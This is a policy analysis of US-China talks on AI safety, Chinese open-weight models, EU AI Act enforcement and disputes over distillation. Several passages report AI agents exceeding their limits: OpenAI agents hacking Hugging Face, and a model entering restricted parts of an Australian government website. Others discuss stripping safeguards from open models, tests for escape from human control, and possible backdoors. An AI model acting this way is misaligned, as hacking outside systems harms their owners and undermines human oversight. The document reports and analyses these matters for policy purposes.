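China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit in November 2023. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed that frontier developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, which includes testing their models. But the governments promised only to identify shared risks and write their own policies, which could differ from country to country. They set no rule on open weights, so China could let Moonshot publish Kimi K3 without breaking any promise it made there.

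The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's North American department, led the Chinese side, which included officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the science and industry ministries and the state planning agency. By the two governments' accounts, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round under Biden.

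When they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covers much less than the Bletchley Declaration but is far clearer about what each government should do. It includes no way to verify that either government complies.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted official contact. Four days after it ended, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two leaders left the details for later. In July, Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda at the next summit.

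US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier responsible for trade talks, in New York on 20 September. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they did not discuss chip export controls. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI. It was the first only within the trade talks, since the Geneva meeting came earlier.

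Xi then visited Washington. As the summit ended on 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that it had produced no formal AI agreement. A few hours later the White House announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel, and Beijing confirmed both the next day. The governments' separate statements, quoted side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely except for the name of the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, but the Chinese government still called it AI. The difference may be trivial, but it is a poor start for officials who must agree on what counts as an incident.

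Both governments promised another exchange in or by November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to compare how they review advanced models before deployment and how they keep people responsible for oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The same day, Trump told the other leaders that the United States would not allow strong regulation of AI.

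The next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent announced a more specific result. He said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "major" is vague, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

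As of early December, the governments do not appear to have announced a separate November session of the AI dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The incident channel

The channel is the most practical measure the two governments have agreed on, but they have published only an outline of it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) compares the two governments' descriptions of the channel.

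| Question | What officials have said | What is still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Who notifies whom? | Either government can alert the other | Whether companies must first report incidents to their own government |
| About what? | A serious incident involving the notifying country's own models | What counts as serious, and whether a modified copy of an open model counts |
| Through which office? | Bessent and He Lifeng lead the wider dialogue | Who staffs the channel |
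| How soon? | Swiftly | Any deadline |
| What happens next? | Nothing specific | Whether the other government must reply, help or keep the information secret |

Two incidents in 2026 show why the threshold matters. In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In June another OpenAI model entered restricted parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during an internal exercise. Both incidents were serious, but neither obviously threatened China. Under a narrow threshold, Washington would not have to tell Beijing about them, while a broad one would require it to tell a rival about an American company's failures. Even a broad threshold would not help Australia, because the channel has only two members.

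Open weights cause a different problem because developers can't monitor how people use downloaded models. If criminals removed the safeguards from a Chinese model and used it to attack a power company in Ohio, the developer would have no record of what they did, so the Chinese government would have nothing to report. It would probably learn of the attack from the United States, which would then use the channel mainly to ask whether the Chinese state was involved.

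That would still be worth having. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche shared Xiao Qian's concern that one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack, and noted that the two governments have no shared criteria for giving notice or responding. Sun Chenghao told Lim and Kok that agreed procedures would help each side establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. With open-weight models, a quick denial could matter a great deal, but only if the other side believed it.

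Earlier hotlines have a discouraging record. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A hotline is useful only if someone with authority answers, and political leaders may prefer not to answer when the other side most needs an explanation.

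The channel could do more about open weights if it also covered dangerous capabilities that developers discover before release, because anyone may have a copy of an open model by the time it causes an incident. Z.ai learned late in training that GLM-5.3 was unexpectedly good at hacking, while it still held the only copy of the weights. If Beijing had passed on that warning, American agencies could have begun preparing before the model became public.

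### Keeping models from non-state actors

In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that the US and Chinese governments would use talks to agree on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Awesome Capital's *Bessent: AI talks with China possible because of US lead* (2026). Releasing model weights openly conflicts with that goal because anyone, including a terrorist group, can download them.

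Taken literally, Bessent's aim would require China to stop publishing its most capable models, or at least to remove their most dangerous abilities first. Yet open weights do not appear to be on the official agenda. The September statements refer only to "risks and benefits" and incidents. Bessent's list for November included checks on advanced systems before release, but China's public summary omitted even those checks. Officials may have discussed open models in private.

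Pre-release checks are the most promising way to bring open weights into the talks. If the two governments agreed on what to test, they would have to discuss what to do with an open model that failed. They could do this without debating whether open source is good in general, on which Xi has taken a public position.

There is some common ground, because China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) also cited the danger from non-state groups when it proposed its export controls. But the draft controls would automatically approve most open releases.

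"Non-state actors" is also too broad a category. It includes Hugging Face, which needed a capable model to defend itself in July. The company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that the safeguards on closed American models had blocked its security team, which then used an open Chinese model (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). His account is a good argument against keeping strong models from everyone outside government, but a weaker one for publishing weights, because a developer can give vetted defenders access without giving it to everybody, as Z.ai did for two weeks.

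Washington also seems to be relying on a different remedy, its technological lead. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that this lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. The lead may help Americans find and fix flaws before attackers do, but it does nothing to stop non-state actors from getting the Chinese models, so it cannot achieve the aim Bessent set in May.

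### APEC and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The two countries came closest to a shared position on open models on 23 July 2026, when both signed an APEC statement on open-source AI that includes the phrase "strong security assurance". APEC works by consensus and its commitments are not binding, so the statement does not oblige either government to test a model or stop a release. "Strong security assurance" could mean testing for dangerous capabilities, but it could equally mean ordinary software security, such as checking downloads for malicious code.

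British and American testers published their assessment of Kimi K3 on the same day. K3's safeguards were so weak that it would have failed any demanding version of the standard, but APEC had no procedure for deciding this or for delaying the release of the weights four days later. The statement is useful mainly because it gives negotiators a phrase that both governments have accepted. They could define it more specifically by agreeing, for example, that "assurance" includes a test of the model's hacking ability with its safeguards removed.

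China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai the same month, with 29 founding members. Roytburg notes that the members include no major Western democracy and that China presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI. Its declared work includes capacity-building and shared rule-making, but membership does not appear to oblige a government to restrain its developers. Most members have no frontier developer. They mainly use models and would gain from cheap access to Chinese ones.

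The organisation could make it harder to negotiate Chinese restrictions on releasing weights. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American chip controls or of rules that would favour a few closed models. If China made a deal with the United States to withhold its best weights, it would be denying technology to the countries it had just invited to share it. But members that run Chinese models in hospitals and ministries have good reason to want them tested, and could ask for test results as part of the help China has promised them.

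The United Nations has produced texts that the United States and China both support, but they are even more general. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted one resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, proposed by the United States, and another on helping developing countries build AI capacity, proposed by China. Each country backed the other's resolution, and neither is binding. In February 2025, however, China signed the final statement of the Paris AI summit and the United States refused.

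At the September meeting of the Security Council, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system. Through the current channel, the two countries are instead setting up alerts before they have agreed on any limit or means of verification. That may not be a mistake, because alerts require fewer concessions, and Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

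### How an agreement would reach a company

An agreement between Trump and Xi would not by itself create a legal duty for Moonshot or DeepSeek. The Chinese government would have to turn it into an order, a licence condition or a regulation, and several agencies could claim responsibility for doing so.

MOFCOM has the best instrument because it could make its proposed export licences depend on test results. It is also close to the talks. 华尔街见闻 reports that He Lifeng and Bessent led the AI dialogue within the existing economic and trade consultation mechanism, and that MOFCOM will use that mechanism to stay in touch with the Americans. But MOFCOM has no obvious expertise in testing AI models.

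The CAC has more relevant experience from reviewing chatbots, and could extend its reviews to published weights if the law clearly allowed it. The industry ministry guides the body that wrote the Chinese AI Safety Commitments, and could ask companies to accept stricter commitments, which would be faster than waiting for a regulator to write a rule. The Shanghai AI Laboratory or another technical institute could carry out the tests. For the incident channel, the police and the national cybersecurity emergency team would probably have to pass on what they knew.

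A Chinese regulator that worries about dangerous content may favour a strict test, while an industry ministry wants Chinese models to spread. The foreign ministry led the delegation in Geneva, but a vice-premier now leads the talks. This helps in one respect, because a vice-premier outranks the ministers whose agencies would have to cooperate. But AI safety is now negotiated alongside tariffs and farm exports, so a trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks, and officials could be tempted to offer a safety measure in exchange for a commercial concession.

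The Treasury leads the talks for the American side, but the Commerce Department writes the chip controls and houses CAISI, which tests Chinese models. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent played down differences with the commerce secretary over chips. If China agreed to review models before release, it would presumably expect American developers to accept something similar. Trump opposes strong regulation, so it is doubtful that Washington could promise this.

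The arrangement does not include companies. Lim and Kok cite Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who expects little change in the competition because firms on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage. A government can notify the other about an incident only if it knows about it, and the developer usually knows first. Each country would therefore need a rule requiring its developers to report serious incidents within a fixed time. China's guidelines on AI emergencies already call for such reports, but compliance is voluntary.

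### Will Beijing bargain in good faith?

Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, argues that China would use safety talks to win concessions and slow its rival down while its own companies carried on as before.

Chinese officials used the Geneva talks to complain about American restrictions, and Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests before the Washington summit. American agencies said in September that six Chinese companies had copied American models on a large scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Beijing called the accusation groundless. China also has strong reasons to continue open release. It would lose a lot by keeping a promise to limit it, and could evade one fairly easily, for instance by choosing lenient tests.

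Beijing might still keep some of its promises. Asking for better access to chips is ordinary bargaining, and governments often keep agreements signed for selfish reasons. China proposed its export controls and described the dangers of open weights in its safety framework without an American concession in return. Those measures are mostly mild or voluntary, but they suggest that some officials take the risks seriously for China's own sake.

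Chinese officials have reasons to doubt American sincerity as well. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Bessent said in May that the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead, and that he spoke of rolling out "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" to the world. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit. Chinese officials could see an American request to stop publishing weights as an attempt to protect the sales of closed American models.

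The argument for narrow technical cooperation is that it does not require either government to decide whether the other is sincere. Sun told Lim and Kok that for an alert system, the two countries need only recognise that they share some vulnerabilities and do not have to establish strategic trust first. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes, but warned that distrust could hold back even these.

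Open weights would make test results shared between the two governments easier to trust, because American testers could check China's results once the weights were released. The check would come too late to stop that release, but it would help the US government decide whether to believe later reports. Chinese testers could not check results for closed American models in the same way, so the Chinese government might reasonably ask for something in return.

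Early warning is probably the best thing the United States could offer, since American companies are likely to discover new dangers first. It could promise to tell China when a frontier model crosses an agreed threshold for hacking or biological risk, without explaining how to build or misuse the model. In return, China would promise to test its own models for the same ability and to delay publishing the weights of any that had it. Each government would get something it wants, and the deal could leave out chip controls.

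If the governments exchange news of a new hacking ability, it could help their intelligence agencies as well as their safety regulators. They could therefore begin with capabilities that developers have already made public, agree on how to measure them, and test the same open model separately. If they could not agree on a score for a model that both had downloaded, negotiating over models that only one of them could see would have little point.

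## Foreign market rules and pressure

Foreign governments can set conditions for Chinese models in their own markets without Beijing's consent. The European Union does this through safety rules that apply to every developer. The United States has mostly targeted Chinese companies, by removing DeepSeek's products from federal agencies, accusing six developers of copying American models and threatening sanctions. The European approach is closer to frontier safety coordination, but no Chinese developer had signed the EU's code of practice by September 2026.

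### When the EU AI Act covers a published model

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Under the European Commission's guidelines, offering weights for download on a public site counts as placing a model on the market. The Act can therefore apply to Moonshot even if the company has no office or paying customers in Europe.

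The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", those that match the most advanced models and could do large-scale harm. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in China's draft export controls. By the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, a model that uses 32 billion parameters at a time, like Kimi K2, would pass the Act's threshold after about 52 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's V3, the basis for R1, used 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens by the company's account, which comes to only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. R1, which shocked investors in January 2025, was thus probably below the threshold. Newer flagship models are much larger and more likely to exceed it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough.

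The Act exempts open-source developers from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. To qualify, a model must have public weights and a licence that lets anyone freely use, change and share it. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Moonshot and Alibaba have both sought a share of hosting companies' revenue, and licences that demand this might not qualify as open source.

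This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Their providers must test them, including by attacking them as a malicious user would, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of human control among the risks providers must address. Incident reporting is a poor fit for open-weight models, but a developer can test a model and assess its risks before publishing anything.

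### Who has signed the European code

A company can show that it complies with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission endorsed. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. Under the code's safety chapter, they must write a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI each promised in Seoul to produce a safety framework, but METR lists none from them. If they signed the European code, a regulator could ask to see their frameworks.

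The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. No Chinese developer was on the list, but neither was the US company Meta. Chinese model developers also did not sign a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, according to 张颖's commentary *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu. About 190 organisations had signed that code, and the only Chinese company the commentary names among them is the computer maker Lenovo.

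张颖 thinks Chinese developers face pressure from both Europe and Beijing, because a company that commits to the European market may run into Beijing's limits on sending frontier models abroad. China's October draft would reduce this problem for open releases by approving them automatically. The draft could still create a conflict if the Commission asked for unpublished technology, since handing that over might count as an export.

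A company can comply without signing, and some of the required documents go only to the Commission. A Chinese developer could therefore be meeting its duties, but there is no public sign of it.

### What Brussels can reach

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order the provider to fix problems and impose fines, Yicai reported that month. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A start-up with a turnover below €500 million would face a fine of at most €15 million. In September, after OpenAI's agents had hacked outside systems, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU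 droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Recalling an open-weight model would have little effect. The Commission could order Moonshot to stop offering Kimi K3 in Europe through its app, API and download pages. But it could not delete the copies already on European companies' servers, and people in Europe could probably still download the files from a foreign site. Fines would put pressure only on a company with business or assets in Europe. A start-up that only publishes weights may have neither, but Alibaba has business there, since Siemens is building Qwen into its product-design software through a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business.

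The Commission also has few people to enforce the Act. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). That autumn, the Commission aimed its public warnings at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had caused the incidents.

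### Removing DeepSeek from federal agencies

On 20 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order requiring federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. DHS had signed it on 24 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. Agencies can request exceptions, and private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek. New York, Texas and Virginia had already restricted DeepSeek on state devices in early 2025.

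DHS said its main concern was that what officials type could end up on DeepSeek's servers in China, to which Chinese law gives the intelligence services wide access. That is a good reason to keep officials off DeepSeek's app, but a weak reason to remove a copy that an agency runs itself. Kyle Miller of Georgetown University told Nikkei Asia, in an article republished by KrASIA, that a self-hosted model "simply cannot" send data back to Beijing. DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other flaws. Jason Corso of the University of Michigan told Nikkei Asia that a hidden backdoor was theoretically possible, but he knew of no documented case.

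The order gives DeepSeek little reason to become safer. The company could fix the flaws in its app, but passing a test or adopting a safety framework would not change the fact that it is based in China. Enforcement will also be difficult because agencies may not know which of their suppliers built a product on DeepSeek's weights (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*).

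### Proposals for a wider ban

After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, US officials considered much stronger measures. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes other ideas, including emergency powers to restrict dealings in Chinese models, disclosure requirements and warning letters from financial regulators. With disclosure, customers would know when a product runs on a Chinese model and could decide whether to use it.

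In response, 179 AI companies signed a letter asking the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI, Google and Amazon later joined them. Anthropic did not sign. It said it opposed a blanket ban on open weights, but wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and action against Chinese companies that copy American models.

The US government does not appear to have adopted a general ban on Chinese models by early December. American cloud companies still sell them, and Amazon began offering GLM-5.3 in October, according to People's Daily's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, is on the Entity List, but the list does not restrict what Americans may buy from the company.

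### The dispute over distillation

The main American complaint is about distillation, in which a developer uses a stronger "teacher" model to train a "student". A developer with the teacher's weights can train the student to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word. Outsiders lack the weights of Claude and GPT, so they can only send questions, collect the answers and train the student to reproduce them. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train an Alibaba model, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

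Distillation is legal and common, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of using answers in this way on an "industrial scale". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies described fake accounts, resellers that hid where requests came from, and prompts designed to extract a model's hidden reasoning. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it, a weaker claim than saying the government ordered it.

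China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, including on Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against the companies, but offered talks. Moonshot had already denied distilling K3 from other models.

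The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary, but the complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms of use. Large-scale copying very probably happened, since several American developers have reported such campaigns. Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

It is less clear that copying explains Chinese progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees copying as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The agencies wrote of "billions" of tokens, and even ten billion would be only about 0.03% of a 36-trillion-token training set. But a few good worked examples can help a lot late in training, so the small volume does not rule out a large effect. Kyle Chan argues more convincingly in *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026)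 that K3 came too close to the best American models for distillation alone to explain the result. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and so has no obvious reason to favor Moonshot, also doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance.

One of the agencies' remedies could hurt safety work. They suggested that American companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers without telling the suspects. The companies would tell legitimate researchers, but a Chinese safety laboratory wrongly flagged as a distiller could end up comparing Chinese models with a degraded American one.

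### Two weeks without Claude

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way around the models' hacking safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (1 July 2026), Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the government had by then reversed its decision on Fable 5. They call the order the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips.

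Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the episode pushed foreigners towards Chinese models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised its availability across borders, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Qwen the day after that. But large models take longer than a day or two to train, so the controls can at most have changed the timing and advertising of these releases. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before the June controls, and price probably explains much of it. 张颖 cites one company that cut its running costs by about 95% when it switched from Claude to DeepSeek.

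The controls probably did more damage to trust. At the G7 summit that month, French president Emmanuel Macron warned of the harm the United States could do by switching off access overnight. A European company that fears such a cutoff has good reason to keep Chinese weights on its own servers, whatever their safety record.

### Making access depend on tests

Just Security proposes a different rule, under which every sufficiently capable model, American or Chinese, would have to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control before anyone could offer it on the US market. Regulators could withdraw a model later if further tests found a problem. The testers could be CAISI, private auditors that CAISI supervises, an industry body or eventually an international agency. China would have little basis to object in principle, since it already makes companies submit chatbots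 for approval before launch.

| | Ban on Chinese models | Access that depends on tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Chinese developers, and anyone in the country who uses or hosts their models | Every developer above a set level of capability |
| What a developer gains by complying | Nothing, because no precaution changes its nationality | Customers, and hosting companies that can legally offer its model |
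| Users in that country | Lose cheap models they can run themselves | Keep the models that pass |
| Users elsewhere | Can still download the weights, but learn nothing about their safety | Can still download them, and can use the test results if testers publish them |

Conditional access is better for coordination than a ban because it rewards developers for taking precautions. A ban would mainly protect American companies' sales, and would give Moonshot no reason to filter hacking data out of its next model's training data. The test results from conditional access could also help countries such as Brazil that use Chinese models but may not have the staff to test them.

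The hardest question is whether to test models with their safeguards on. An open model could pass with safeguards on and then become dangerous once a user removes them. If testers turn safeguards off, the leading American models would do worse than K3 because they are better at hacking. A sensible test would examine each model in the form that attackers could get. Testers would leave on the filters that run on closed developers' servers, but open models would have to pass without any. Chinese companies would probably call that discriminatory, but the same rule would apply to Meta's and Nvidia's open models.

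An open-weight developer could pass the tests by removing dangerous knowledge before release, as Moonshot began to do with K3.1 Pro. But if the pass mark were strict, open models near the frontier might all fail, and the tests would then amount to a ban. If testing began only after publication, as with DeepSeek V4, failing would cost the developer hosting revenue but would not stop the weights from spreading.

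The Nikkei Asia article cites reports from August that the US administration had excluded open models from its voluntary safety review of advanced models. American companies do not always accept outside testing either. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to give UK AISI its latest model before release.

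### Does pressure bring developers closer?

Pressure has not ended contact between the two governments or stopped companies from engaging on safety. Bessent and He Lifeng discussed an AI incident channel 12 days after the distillation accusation. Z.ai has been under American export restrictions for longer than the other leading developers, yet it answered the Future of Life Institute's survey and delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for testing. It had signed the Seoul commitments before it was restricted, so the restrictions probably did little to create its interest in safety.

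The best evidence that foreign pressure helps concerns hacking risks. British and American testers published the results of K3's hacking tests in July, and within three months Z.ai had delayed a release and Moonshot had filtered its training data. Foreign governments published no comparable assessment of K3's biological risks, and Chinese developers have been less visibly cautious about those risks. This fits the idea that developers respond when outsiders identify a fault they can fix. But Chinese officials were also worried about hacking, and GLM-5.3's abilities had surprised Z.ai, so the foreign tests may have made little difference.

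There is less evidence that broad threats work. Moonshot published K3's weights on schedule despite the July talk of sanctions. Chip controls may even reduce safety if they leave developers less computing power for testing.

European pressure is harder to judge because the Commission has had its powers for only four months. Alibaba would be a good first case, as it has European customers to lose. The Commission could ask Alibaba for its risk assessment of the largest Qwen model and learn whether one exists. But Alibaba might leave the European market rather than comply. Tencent's licence for its 2024 model Hunyuan-Large excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea. When a developer excludes the EU, the Commission's guidelines shift the developer's duties to the company that builds the model into a product for Europe, and that company cannot test the model before its weights are public.

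## Whether many independent actors can be bound

Every method of binding Chinese developers faces the objection that another developer can release what one withholds. If Moonshot withholds a dangerous model and DeepSeek publishes an equally capable one a month later, Moonshot loses customers and attackers are delayed by only a month. Governments have the same problem. If Beijing stopped all its companies from publishing, an American or French developer could still release a similar model. The strength of the objection depends on how many developers there are, who decides for them, and what defenders can do with a short delay.

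### The futility argument

In its strongest form, the argument is that restraint by one laboratory or country achieves nothing if another publishes an equal model soon afterwards. It applies with special force to open weights. A careful company that sells a closed model can at least refuse dangerous customers, but a single careless publication gives those customers a model of their own. If *n* developers would be ready to publish a given dangerous ability at times t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, the public gets it at

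T = min(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ).

Restraint by anyone except the earliest developer changes nothing. Restraint by the earliest gains only the time until the next one publishes.

In July 2025, OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for extra safety tests. It fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, concluded that the model was no more dangerous than existing ones, and released it. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks but presented no comparable tests. Withholding gpt-oss would have delayed public access to that level of capability by a few weeks at most.

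OpenAI's comparison with existing models and Moonshot's limit on hacking ability both loosen when a rival releases a more dangerous model. DeepSeek's risk policy partly shares this weakness, because a DeepSeek model can drop from L2 to the lighter requirements of L1 when a rival publishes a stronger open model.

But the argument assumes that the rival's model is equally dangerous, and models with similar general scores can differ a lot in hacking ability, as Kimi K3 did from its American competitors. It also assumes that developers do not influence each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them (Amodei, 2026). After a few did so, he writes, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. This is Anthropic's own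 account of its influence, and Chinese developers mostly recruit from a different pool. Still, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek all announced precautions within four months of each other, which is hard to explain if each ignored the others.

### Pauses that depend on rivals

US laboratories accept much of the futility argument when they talk about pausing. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon be able to build their own successors, and said the world should have the option to slow down. But it would slow down or pause only if other frontier laboratories did the same under verifiable conditions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as writing that a meaningful pause would require "multiple well-resourced labs at or near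 the frontier, in multiple countries". CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) names the United States and China as the most important of those countries. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's argument that one laboratory stopping alone "would change who the front-runner is" and little else.

Employees of the laboratories took a similar position in July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 1,324 signatures on "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. The signatories did not promise to slow down themselves. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma in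 the headline of *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Everyone may be safer if all the laboratories slow down, but each laboratory does better by continuing, whatever the others do.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Then developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic committed unconditionally only to the first step.

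Amodei's essay proposed an AI slowdown and also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry responded angrily. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) accused the American executives of trying to maintain their market dominance. A state newspaper has an interest in making that accusation, but a Chinese developer could reasonably ask why it should slow down for a competitor that also wants to cut off its chips.

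The laboratories have been a little less rigid in practice. OpenAI paused its model training after its agents hacked Hugging Face. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic disclosed its own training delay in November. Neither company waited for China to act. These delays do not refute the futility argument, because a company with a lead of several months can lose a few weeks and still be ahead.

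Pausing is also a much bigger sacrifice than withholding weights. A Chinese developer that kept its weights private would lose some users and publicity, and that loss could be serious for a company short of chips, but it could go on training models, selling access to them and catching up with its rivals. American laboratories' refusal to pause unilaterally is therefore weak evidence that Chinese developers could never agree to limit open releases.

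### Six promises or one

The following example is purely illustrative, because nobody knows how likely any developer is to keep a promise. Suppose six developers each promise to withhold the weights of any model above some level of danger, and each keeps its promise with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that at least one breaks it is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47.

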